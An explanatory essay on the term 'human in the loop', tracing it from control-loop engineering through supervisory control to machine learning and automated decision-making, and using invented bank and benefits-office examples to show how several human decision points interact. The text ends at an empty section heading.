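# The meaning of "human in the loop" and its use for systems with several human decision points

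## Control loops and the origin of the phrase

A "human in the loop" is a person whose input an automated process needs, or is designed to accept, before it learns, decides or acts. Engineers first used the phrase, as "man in the loop", for pilots and other operators who were part of a control circuit. It now also covers people who label data for machine learning, officials who sign off an algorithm's recommendation, officers who authorise a weapon to fire, and users who approve the steps of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks largely by itself.

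The phrase "human in the loop" implies one human and one loop, but in many processes several people make decisions at different points. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with software. One employee labelled the old loans from which the software learned, and a manager picked the score below which it refuses an application. A clerk reviews the borderline cases, a senior colleague countersigns the clerk's decisions, and somebody else hears appeals. All five make choices that affect who gets a loan, and the phrase does not specify which of them is the human in the loop, partly because it originated with a kind of machine for which this question did not arise.

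### What a control loop is

A control loop is a circuit in which measurements lead to actions, and those actions affect the next measurement. In the heating system of a block of flats, for example, a sensor (the thermometer) reads 17 degrees. A controller compares that with the target of 20 and calculates the difference, which engineers call the error. It then turns on an actuator (the burner). The rooms warm up, the next reading gives a smaller error, and the controller turns the burner down.

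A person can replace the controller in this circuit. With a thermometer and a valve, the caretaker can compare the temperatures and turn the valve by hand. Wartime engineers studied gunners and pilots in this role. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer and a founder of the field, credits Tustin in 1944 and James, Nichols and Phillips in 1947 with the first published models of a human operator in a control system. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), he adds that they used the same kinds of equations that engineers already applied to machines.

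By the 1960s those equations had become fairly detailed. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume for NASA with the subtitle "Man in the Loop", gives this approximation for a pilot who watches an error on a display and tries to cancel it:

Y(ω) = K · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jωT_L) / [(1 + jωT_I)(1 + jωT_N)]

Y is the pilot's output divided by the error he sees, for an error that swings back and forth at frequency ω (j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of shifts in timing). K is the gain, or how hard the pilot pushes for a given error. The delay τ is his reaction time, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and T_N is the lag of his nerves and muscles, usually put at 0.1 seconds. T_L describes how much he reacts to where the error is heading, and T_I how much he smooths it out. He adjusts K, T_L and T_I without conscious effort until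 the whole loop is stable. A separate term, the "remnant", covers whatever the equation misses. The model has exactly one operator, so the singular "human" in "human in the loop" is accurate here.

Smith already doubted that a person was just another component. Hardware corrects the current error, whereas a pilot compares the desired state with the state that will result if nothing changes, and plans a series of actions. The pilot also takes perhaps 15 to 30 seconds to adjust, a delay that Smith thought could be catastrophic in an emergency.

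### Supervisory control

Once a building has a thermostat, the caretaker no longer turns the heating valve himself. He sets the target temperature, checks the boiler now and then, and shuts it down if something smells wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. The term was used in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, defines it strictly as an arrangement in which "one or more human operators" set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The simplest case it gives is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that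 stops the doors from closing.

They also break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at very short intervals, interventions lead back to new instructions at longer ones, and lessons feed into new plans at the longest. So the caretaker alone closes three loops when he adjusts the thermostat today, reprogrammes it after a breakdown and draws up next winter's schedule. One supervisor with one computer may also look after many lower-level control systems.

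By 1984, engineers therefore no longer assumed one human and one loop. They allowed for several operators, several nested loops and several machines under one person, but the phrase "human in the loop" stayed the same.

### The other loop

"Loop" has a different meaning in everyday English, where a colleague who asks to stay in the loop wants people to keep her informed. Dictionary.com's entry *in the loop* traces the idiom to the 1970s and explains the loop as a circle of people among whom information or responsibility circulates. Merriam-Webster's entry *the loop* defines it more loosely as a group of people who know about something or who have influence or control over it.

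Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want to keep them apart. In an information loop, news passes under the eyes of everyone on the list, and normally nobody has to act. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors, instructions go back out to actuators, and action of some kind is the default. (They go on to argue that deployed decision systems contain no loop in either direction worth the name, a stronger claim that does not follow from the distinction alone.)

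The distinction starts to matter when several people are involved. A bank could copy nine managers into every loan decision and truthfully say it has nine humans in the loop, in the informational sense, even if none of them could change the outcome.

Nobody seems sure how the idiom and the engineering term are related. Political Dictionary's *Out of the Loop* lists three proposed origins for the idiom: aircraft control systems, military command and, in the columnist William Safire's view, electrical circuits. It dates the idiom's wide use to the Iran-Contra scandal of the Reagan years. Engineers used the words earlier, so the idiom could have been borrowed from them.

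### Three lineages

The phrase is hard to date because the idea came before the wording. *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems* (Beals, April 1952) has the concept in its title but not the phrase. The words "in the loop" appear by 1961 in *X-15 pilot-in-the-loop and redundancy evaluation* (Nagel, 1961), a conference paper on a rocket-powered research aircraft, though an older use may well exist. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, still referred to a closed-loop system with "an actively participating human operator". In July 1967 Smith put "Man in the Loop" on a title page and used it in the text without explaining it, which suggests that his readers already knew it.

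The phrase spread from there into separate fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages, and the person does a different job in each.

In aviation and process control, the person is there to prevent harm. Smith describes how the pilot's role moved from stabilising the aircraft to managing its systems. A pilot who may have to take over must follow what the automatic control is doing. Smith concludes, somewhat oddly, that since the pilot has to behave as if he were an essential part of the loop, designers "may as well" make him one. This could give pilots tasks that automatic systems would have done efficiently.

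In the later debate about weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises force. Smith also wrote about missiles, and remarked that their control had developed without man in the loop, but he meant steering. A missile that steers itself after an officer has ordered the launch has no human in its steering loop, though a human authorised the attack. According to the newsletter Intentful, in *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, the US Air Force expected in a May 2009 planning document that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The motive was at least partly staffing. By the newsletter's account, having one pilot control several aircraft would cut the number of pilots needed for fifty combat air patrols from 570 to 150. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, campaigning against autonomous weapons, turned the wording into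 a classification with three categories, in, on and out of the loop.

In machine learning, the person supplies data or feedback. People demonstrate a task, grade a model's answers, or correct the outputs it is least certain about, and developers train the next version on the result. The plural suits this use of the phrase, and Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise that supplies such labour, chose its name to refer to a collective rather than one person. Its workers label training images one at a time and may never see the decisions the finished model makes about anyone.

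Mitchell and colleagues think the three lineages have now converged on the user of an AI agent. The same person is supposed to prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, while developers may use the record of those interactions for further training. This seems to describe the job accurately. The convergence also means that a claim about a "human in the loop" can be true in the third sense but give no assurance in the first.

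### In, on and out of the loop, and in command

The heating system can show all the standard terms.

If the controller determines that the boiler should fire but waits for the caretaker to press a button, the caretaker is in the loop and can stop the boiler from firing by withholding approval. If the caretaker watches a screen and can switch the boiler off, but the boiler fires unless he intervenes, he is on the loop. If the boiler runs in a locked basement with no screen or switch, people are out of the loop.

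Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use "out of the loop" to describe someone who has lost track of what the automation is doing. The caretaker may have a screen and a working switch but may not have followed the system for weeks, so that he could not say which pump is running. The first sense concerns authority and this one concerns knowledge, so a caretaker who presses the approval button every morning without looking is in the loop in the first sense but out of it in the second.

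The human in command is the owner, who decided whether to install automatic heating, in which flats, and whether it should keep tenants comfortable or merely stop the pipes from freezing. She may never touch the controls. Writers do not always keep this role distinct from that of the human in the loop. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), which credits its terms to EU guidelines of 2019, associates human in command with ultimate authority over a system's objectives. But the example it gives is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. This is hard to distinguish from its example of a human in the loop, a researcher who reviews an AI's choice of trial participants, because both researchers review outputs. Neither example includes the person who decided that the trial should use AI.

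### Why a person in the loop may not be able to help

Each of these positions depends on the person being able to do the job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself undermines that ability. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. The skills needed to take over decay without use, and a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong and the operator needs more skill than normal. Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer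 is used because it decides faster and on more information than a person could, nobody can check its decisions in real time, which is why Bainbridge calls monitoring an "impossible task". Adding a second person does not obviously help. If the operator's job is only to call a supervisor, the supervisor will be no more able to take over unless he too has kept in practice. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" in this sense, to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply the criticism to their own field's standard remedies, including training and procedures.

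Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, whereas Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an experiment. They automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies stored expert knowledge) and studied what happened after the program failed. They focused on situation awareness, meaning whether people perceive and understand the state of what they are supposed to be controlling. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and they call this handicap in taking over the out-of-the-loop performance problem. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Wilson and colleagues point out that the loop these operators had dropped out of was mainly informational. *Level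 of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed up by exploring intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

Even alert and informed people can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues list it alongside anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. In the early 1980s, Sheridan and Hennessy cited a similar finding by Wood that fairly inexperienced operators might hand a task to an algorithm despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. Bainbridge, by contrast, describes a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

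### Decision points

"Human in the loop" is therefore a poor unit for counting. A more useful unit is the decision point, a step at which a person's choice can change what the process does next. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for the approvals that an agent requests from its user, but it applies equally well to setting a target or pulling a plug. It excludes the nine managers on the bank's copy list because they only receive information.

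One person can be responsible for several decision points. In the block of flats, two people hold four: the owner chooses what the heating is for, and the caretaker sets the target, approves the morning start and can shut the boiler down. If the building's rules require both the caretaker and a gas engineer to sign before a restart after a leak, they share a fifth. Someone who approves forty steps of an AI agent's work in an afternoon handles forty decision points alone, with the same knowledge and blind spots each time and less patience as the afternoon goes on.

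The bank had five decision points and five employees. A small lender might give all five decisions to one person, who would label the old loans, set the cut-off, review the borderline cases, countersign those reviews and hear the appeals, but a flowchart of its process would look the same as the bank's.

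## What the phrase means in data science and automated decisions

Fields differ on whether the bank employee who labelled the old loans counts as a human in the loop. Many machine-learning researchers would treat her as the standard case, while a compliance officer would probably mean the clerk who reviews applications. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the current usage a Tower of Babel and give a similar pair of examples: an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system, and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. These two roles may not overlap, since the annotator never deals with a job applicant and the manager may never change the model.

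### People who shape the model

An annotator supplies the right answers for a set of examples. At the bank, she reads old loan files and marks each loan as sound or unsound, and a program then looks for patterns that connect the files to her marks. This all happens before the software scores its first applicant. If she marks every loan to a taxi driver as unsound, the model will probably learn to refuse taxi drivers. She has a lot of influence, but she doesn't oversee decisions, because she can't stop or correct the refusal of any particular driver.

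In active learning, the program also chooses which files she reads. One round goes like this:

1. The bank has 200 labelled files and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The program trains a model on the 200.
2. The model assigns each unlabelled file a probability p that the loan is sound. Suppose four of the files get 0.03, 0.48, 0.71 and 0.96.
3. The program calculates how uncertain each prediction is. A common measure is u = 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which is highest (0.5) when p is exactly one half. The four files score 0.03, 0.48, 0.29 and 0.04.
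4. The program selects the file with the highest score, here the second, and shows it to the expert. She reads it and marks the loan as unsound.
5. The program adds the file to the labelled set, which now has 201 files, and trains the model again. The probabilities for the remaining files shift, and the next round starts from the new ones.

The purpose is to get an accurate model from fewer labels, which matters when each label takes an expert's time. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) object in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that the method assumes people like to work as efficient labelling machines. The expert only answers the algorithm's queries. If she notices that all the difficult files come from one branch, the algorithm has no step for reporting it. The learning process needs her in every round, but she has no part in deciding anybody's application.

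Raters supply preferences instead of answers. To train a chatbot, developers show a person two replies to the same request and record which one she prefers. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its replies highly. People who report unsuitable videos on a video site do a similar job, perhaps without knowing it. Natarajan and colleagues use the example of a video recommender, where the person may be an ally who corrects the system or an adversary who feeds it bad material. In both cases the system uses the input but selects the videos itself, so its designers have to estimate how far to trust each contributor. Rating looks more like oversight than labelling does, because the rater reacts to something the system produced, although her rating affects only later outputs and may be one of many thousands.

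The data scientist handles the design, choosing the data, the variables and the measure of success, and changing them when the results are poor. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) also includes work at this stage, sorting the research into data preprocessing, annotation, and model training and inference (using a trained model on new cases). Subject experts can contribute to the design without being programmers. Natarajan and colleagues describe methods that use an expert's advice to constrain what the model may learn or to provide an initial version of its structure.

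Design choices can give a form of control over decisions that Baum and Laux call anticipatory. Somebody sets limits before the system runs, inspects how it behaves in use, and revises the limits. The bank manager who sets the cut-off score and reconsiders it every quarter has this kind of control, and by moving the cut-off slightly she may change more outcomes than the clerk does in a year of reviews. Setting a cut-off that nobody could revisit would count as ordinary design rather than anticipatory control. However, Baum and Laux describe a manager who can revise the cut-off as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

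### People who handle the outputs

The next person in the process reviews low-confidence outputs. Suppose the bank's software approves applications when p is above 0.9, refuses them when p is below 0.1, and refers the rest to the clerk. Out of 1,000 applications, she might receive 150. She decides each of these before any decision takes effect, so she has real oversight of those 150 cases but none of the other 850.

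The arrangement relies on p to indicate where the errors are. A model can assign 0.97 to an application unlike anything in its training data, in which case the clerk will never see it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists among its "flawed assumptions" the belief that automated systems will hand control to people in atypical situations.

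A final decision-maker makes the decision in every case, after seeing the model's output. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending and still has to decide on parole. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication for clinical research, reserves "human in the loop" for arrangements of this type, in which a human must decide before an output is final, and complains that people often use the term more broadly. But *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, calls the same arrangement "machine/algorithm-in-the-loop" decision-making. It notes that "human-in-the-loop" often refers to interactive training, in which a person's input improves the model. The judge would not be a human in the loop in that sense.

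The judge has more formal power over the outcome than anyone else described so far. That power does not necessarily mean she oversees the software, since Baum and Laux count even a rubber-stamped sign-off as a necessary step.

### Variation between fields

Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2023), in *The Human in the Loop in Automated Production Processes*, compared the phrase across five fields. Human-factors engineers use it when they analyze control loops. In simulation, it means that a real person takes part in the simulated process, because a deterministic computer model can't reproduce people's unpredictable behavior. Data analysts use it for people who step in when there are problems with the data, and machine-learning researchers use it for people who improve models. The most concrete definitions came from work on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and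 acts on its physical surroundings. Overall, they found that writers often used the phrase but almost never defined it concisely.

Fröhlich and colleagues also ask "Who is said human?", and their examples show that there can be more than one answer. In a warehouse with automated vehicles, the human could be a foreworker, a fleet coordinator, a worker on site or the driver of a semi-automated vehicle. They cite Moray and Hancock's model of a factory as nested loops, with the physical plant innermost, the operators around it and management outermost. They consider the concept useful for designing systems with few loops, but its value more questionable for complex arrangements such as teams of humans and robots.

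This short workshop paper did not count how often each meaning occurs, and Baum and Laux also deliberately skipped a broad literature review. The closest available count is of related terms. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a systematic review, found that seven of 24 articles used both "interaction" and "collaboration", apparently as synonyms, and that seven used no term at all for what happened between the users and the AI. Usage seems to vary a great deal, but these sources do not show which meaning is most common.

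### One person, one decision, one moment

The published definitions differ in how many people, which decisions and which moments they cover.

| Definition | People | Decisions | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crootof and colleagues | An individual | A single, particular one | While the algorithm and the person reach it |
| Baum and Laux | "A human" without whom there is no output | All outputs of a given process | While the system runs |
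| European Commission expert group | Not specified | Every decision cycle | During each cycle |
| Stanford HAI | "Humans" | Not specified | Feedback, correction or final decision |
| *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* | Not specified | Not specified | Any stage from data collection to use |

The narrowest of these comes from three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). In *Humans in the Loop*, they define a human in the loop as somebody "involved in a single, particular decision" in which an algorithm also plays a part. They include a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool, and a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search halfway through. They also include people whom others would describe as "on the loop", since the ability to change an individual decision is enough. They deliberately don't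 require the person to be effective, because they want to study laws that put people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do the job.

At the bank, this definition covers the clerk and the senior colleague who countersigns. It leaves out the annotator and the manager who set the cut-off. The officer who hears appeals is a borderline case. Crootof and colleagues think a review arguably counts if it comes immediately, before the bank acts on the decision.

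Crootof and colleagues adopt the definition but call it "inherently misleading". They use it because lawmakers tend to think this way and because an individual reviewer is an easy target for regulation. They object that, by focusing on one decision, the definition hides most of the people involved in an automated system. People also choose the system's design, select its training data, pose the question it answers, act on the answer and evaluate it afterwards.

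Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the task. In their example of a lift, if the task is to move the cabin to a requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Whether a lift met a rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore depend on a boundary that the rule might not specify.

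Crootof and colleagues think a regulator who considers only the reviewer will regulate the reviewer, who can do no more than the system allows. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed focusing on the functions of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues reply that this leaves out the people who build and train systems that recommend targets, although those systems can also have lethal effects. The criticism is persuasive, but if engineers, insurers and city planners are all in the loop of a self-driving lorry, as they suggest could be the case, then hardly any system lacks a human in the loop and the phrase no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

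Baum and Laux use a causal test instead, which agrees with the heating example. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, because the process cannot produce an output without her, and a person on the loop to a switch.

The test works less well with several people or with selective review. If the clerk and her senior colleague must both sign, each of them is in the loop. But if the bank has five interchangeable clerks, the process could produce a decision without any particular one of them. On a literal reading, no individual clerk is then in the loop, even though every borderline application needs a clerk. The bank's referral rule causes a different problem. Across all 1,000 applications, the clerk is neither a gate nor merely a switch, because 850 go through without her and the other 150 wait for her. Baum and Laux can answer that the process has to be specified first, and they do say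 that the category depends on this. The borderline cases would then be one process and the confident ones another. So the statement "this system has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which decisions it covers.

*What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), takes the opposite approach. It covers systems in which people "provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions", so the annotator, the clerk and the judge all qualify. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) is similarly broad about when a person may be involved, but calls all such involvement "human oversight mechanisms". That seems wrong for data collection, because someone who labels images oversees nothing, yet a company could use this definition to report her work as oversight.

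Some of the confusion comes from paraphrase. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), presented by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, are a common source for the European terms. They define human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in the web guide *Human Agency and Oversight*. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarised the definition as human intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, and datacraft's data-science guide *Human oversight* summarised it as human intervention in every decision.

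These are three different requirements. If the bank handles 10,000 applications, the original wording requires that somebody be able to intervene in each of them. The data-science guide's version requires somebody to actually intervene in each one. The law firm's version requires only one person at each stage of development and use, and none of them has to look at an individual application. Both paraphrases also omit the word "capability". With that word, the expert group's human in the loop is close to what Baum and Laux call a human on the loop.

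Few of these definitions cover what happens when there are several people. The 2017 paper *Society-in-the-Loop* begins with "a human operator" in a control process and later refers to a "human expert, or group of experts". It treats the expert and the group as interchangeable there because it disputes the idea that putting either in the loop solves the problem of regulation. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines human oversight, a related term, as the active involvement of "at least one human operator", which allows for more people but doesn't specify whether a second would have to do anything different from the first.

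### Human in the loop or AI in the loop

Natarajan and colleagues propose sorting systems by who controls the decision. They call a system human-in-the-loop if the AI decides and people supply corrections or advice, and AI-in-the-loop if a person decides and the AI supplies suggestions. They think many systems labeled human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop.

Their example of AI-in-the-loop is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The software suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may answer that relieving the patient's acute pain matters more, or that she hadn't known about the diabetes and will change the prescription. Without the software, she would still be treating the patient. In the video recommender, by contrast, the person only adds information to a process that the AI controls.

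The difference affects how to test a system. Accuracy on past data is a reasonable measure for the recommender. For the physician's software, it matters more whether patients do better when she has it, and a more accurate model might not help if she can't understand its suggestions or doesn't believe them. Errors in a human-in-the-loop system can also come from advisers who aren't credible, whereas in an AI-in-the-loop system they can come from how the person interprets the output.

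Under this terminology, the annotator and the rater are humans in the loop, but the judge with the risk score is not, because she is in control. If an official tried to reassure the public by saying that a system had a human in the loop, the statement would therefore mean that the AI makes the decisions.

Some of Natarajan and colleagues' own examples are hard to classify. They classify fraud detection as human-in-the-loop, with the AI flagging suspicious transactions and humans confirming them. But if the bank blocks a card only after an investigator confirms the fraud, the investigator seems to make the decision. Natarajan and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that the two types are usually nested. Checking for interactions between two drugs is a well-defined task that suits a human-in-the-loop system, and it is part of general diagnosis, which suits AI-in-the-loop. Similarly,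 in lending, software may control the credit score while people control the lending policy. The question "who is in control?" therefore has no single answer for a process with several decision points, and one has to ask it at each of them.

Other writers distinguish "human-in-the-loop" from "AI-in-the-loop" differently. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) separates them by who does most of the work. Its software extracts data from research papers and a researcher checks every item. By that definition the system is human-in-the-loop, because the AI does most of the work. Natarajan and colleagues could well call it AI-in-the-loop, because the researcher makes the final decision on every item. Stanford HAI also reversed the phrase for a 2022 conference, whose message was that humans are in charge and AI is "in-the-loop".

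### Whether decision systems have a loop

Wilson and colleagues reject both the original phrase and its reversal. They argue that swapping the human and the AI still implies that there is a loop, and reduces many possible arrangements to positions on a single line. They call careless use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it presents a product in the best possible light and leaves out its drawbacks. As a reason for suspicion, they cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. This is a demanding comparison, since a combination can do worse than the better partner and still do better than the weaker one.

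Wilson and colleagues' central argument is that a decision system has no loop for a human to be in, because it has no return path. A control loop ends where it started, but a decision system takes in information from many places, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to go back to each of them. For example, an applicant's income and payment history go in and a refusal comes out.

They make an exception for interactive machine learning, where people's feedback changes the model, and accept that this is a loop. But they say, without citing evidence, that such systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. They also say that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight.

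Suppose the bank keeps the clerk's decisions on January's 150 borderline applications. At the end of the month, the data scientist adds them to the training data and trains a new model. In February, the new model assigns different probabilities and refers different applications to the clerk, whose decisions help train March's model. Her decisions affect which cases she sees next, so this is a loop in the engineering sense. It requires only a record of her decisions and monthly retraining. The claim that deployed decision systems have no return path is therefore too general, though it holds for a model that its developers train once and then leave alone.

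Wilson and colleagues make a stronger case about oversight. Baum and Laux distinguish between a review that can still change the decision at hand and one that can only change later decisions. If the bank holds all its refusals until Friday for the clerk to review, she can still stop each one despite the delay. If she reviews them after the letters have gone out and her corrections are used only to train the next model, an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused in January stays refused. The applicant could appeal, but then the return path depends on her starting it.

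The loop may not correct errors. If the clerk usually accepts the software's suggestion, the new training data will consist largely of the old model's suggestions recorded as her decisions, and retraining will reinforce them. The bank also finds out whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have done so.

Wilson and colleagues advise readers who come across "human in the loop" to ask whether it refers to training or inference and, if inference, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect. At a bank that retrains its model every month, the phrase refers to both. When the clerk approves a loan in January, she decides one person's application and also, perhaps without knowing it, labels an example for February's model.

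## How several human decisions in one process affect one another

When the bank retrains its model on the clerk's decisions, those decisions change which cases she will see next month. Most organisations split such work among several people, so one person's decision changes how many cases a colleague receives, how long he has for each, or what he knows about them.

### An invented example

In this fictitious example, a benefits office uses software to screen claims for fraud. Annotators read old files and label each one as fraudulent or honest. A data scientist chooses the target, which is what the model should predict. She might pick "fraud that an investigator proved" or "a file that an investigator found suspicious", and the two targets would produce different models. A manager sets the threshold, the score above which the software flags a claim. A caseworker reviews the flagged claims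 and either clears them or passes them on to a supervisor, who decides whether to suspend payment. An appeals officer hears complaints from people whose payments were suspended. The office records the outcomes, and the next year the data scientist uses them as new labels.

Suppose 10,000 claims come in and 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and 490 of the honest ones, so the caseworker gets 650 claims. She forwards 144 of the fraudulent claims and 98 of the honest ones.

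The reviewer catches 90% of the fraudulent claims she sees and clears 80% of the honest ones. But the office as a whole catches only 72% of the fraud, because 40 fraudulent claims never reach her. Of the 242 files she sends to the supervisor, 98 (about 40%) concern honest people, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones three to one among the flagged claims.

The manager is unhappy about the 40 missed frauds and lowers the threshold. The model now flags 180 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones, for a total of 1,160 files. If the caseworker has 325 hours for the work, her time per file drops from 30 minutes to just under 17.

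| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged, original threshold | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed on, original threshold | 144 | 98 | 242 |
| Flagged, lower threshold | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Passed on, if she works as accurately as before | 162 | 196 | 358 |
| Passed on, if haste makes her less accurate | 144 | 294 | 438 |

Even if she stays as accurate as before, most of the files she now passes on concern honest people. The last row shows the results if, with half as much time, she catches 80% of the fraud instead of 90% and wrongly passes on 30% of the honest claims instead of 20%. The office then catches exactly as much fraud as before the change, but sends three times as many honest claimants to the supervisor. An auditor who looked only at the caseworker's error rates would conclude that she had become careless.

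*Flow-by-Flow (2026)* expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review of one output takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. At the old threshold the caseworker needed 650 × 0.5 = 325 hours, exactly the time she had. At the new one she would need 580 hours. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, which were of lower average validity. Time pressure made those examiners more lenient, but it could make a benefits caseworker harsher if she has to write a justification for clearing a claim but not for passing it on, because passing it on would then be quicker.

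*Queue & AI (2026)* presents a theoretical model in which a reviewer with a long queue may not spread her time evenly. As her time becomes scarcer, her best strategy is to raise the level of suspicion below which she ignores files, and to look less closely at the rest. In the model, this happens when risky files become more common, so she checks least when checking would be most useful.

### Four relations between decisions

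The office's decisions depend on one another in four different ways.

**Sequence with vetoes.** A suspension needs a flag from the model, a referral from the caseworker and approval from the supervisor. Either of the two people can stop it and neither can bring it about alone. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, call this a hierarchy. Their reviewers judge projects, accepting a good one with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. If two reviewers must both agree, a good project gets through with probability p₁² and a bad one with p₂². Bad projects become rarer, but so do good ones. (Squaring assumes that the second reviewer judges afresh, and how much the supervisor adds depends heavily on whether she does.)

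**Alternatives where one approval suffices.** Suppose a claimant who has lost her benefit can complain to the appeals officer or to an outside ombudsman, and either can restore it. Sah and Stiglitz call this a polyarchy. If each reviewer independently accepts a complaint with probability p, the chance that at least one accepts it is p(2 − p). If each accepts 70% of justified complaints and 10% of unjustified ones, at least one accepts 91% of the justified complaints and 19% of the unjustified ones. If both had to agree, the figures would be 49% and 1%.

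Which arrangement is better depends on the complaints on which the two reviewers would disagree. If restoring the benefit in those cases does more good than harm on average, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, the office should require two. Organisations can also combine the two arrangements. If the office used two pairs of reviewers and restored the benefit when both members of either pair approved, it would accept 74% of justified complaints and 2% of unjustified ones. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's, but each complaint could need up to four reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would produce perfect decisions, and that only the cost of the extra reviews prevents this.

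The same steps can act as a sequence for one outcome and as a set of alternatives for another. If three people must all agree before a claim is suspended, any one of them can keep it in payment. Fraudulent and honest claimants therefore both have three chances to avoid suspension.

Human decisions are **nested** when one person sets the terms on which another decides. The manager doesn't review or veto claims, but by moving the threshold she changed how many files the caseworker received, how much time she had for each, and what share of them were honest. The caseworker can't reverse this. She can clear any flagged claim, but she has no way to call up claims the model didn't flag. The data scientist's choice of target sets the terms for both of them, because it determines what the score measures.

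Human decisions in one process can sit in nested loops, and the same person may take part in more than one. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* describes oversight as a control loop around the task and gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system. When she overrides a wrong result and also reports the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the wider system, she takes part in both the inner loop and the outer one.

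Human decisions can affect one another through **feedback**, when one person's decisions become another's data. Suppose the supervisor approves all 242 suspensions at the original threshold, and 30 of the 98 honest people appeal and win. The archive now lists 212 frauds. That is close to the true figure of 200, but 68 of the 212 are honest people who lost their appeals or never made one, and 56 real frauds (40 that the model missed and 16 that the caseworker cleared) are recorded as honest claims. Next year's model will be trained on these labels as if they were all correct. The appeals officer has therefore been labelling training data, as have, in a way, the claimants who didn't appeal.

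Medicine has the same difficulty. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring (2025)* gives the example of a clinician who examines a patient's breast, orders a mammogram if the examination is worrying, and orders a biopsy if the mammogram is too. Only the biopsy reveals whether there is cancer, so the data don't show whether patients who left the process earlier had it. Statisticians already knew of this problem for single decisions, and the paper extends it to a series of decisions, modeling the clinicians' choices together with the disease. It reports better estimates of risk for the whole population than methods that ignore patients whose outcomes are missing.

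### Why the phrase picks out nobody

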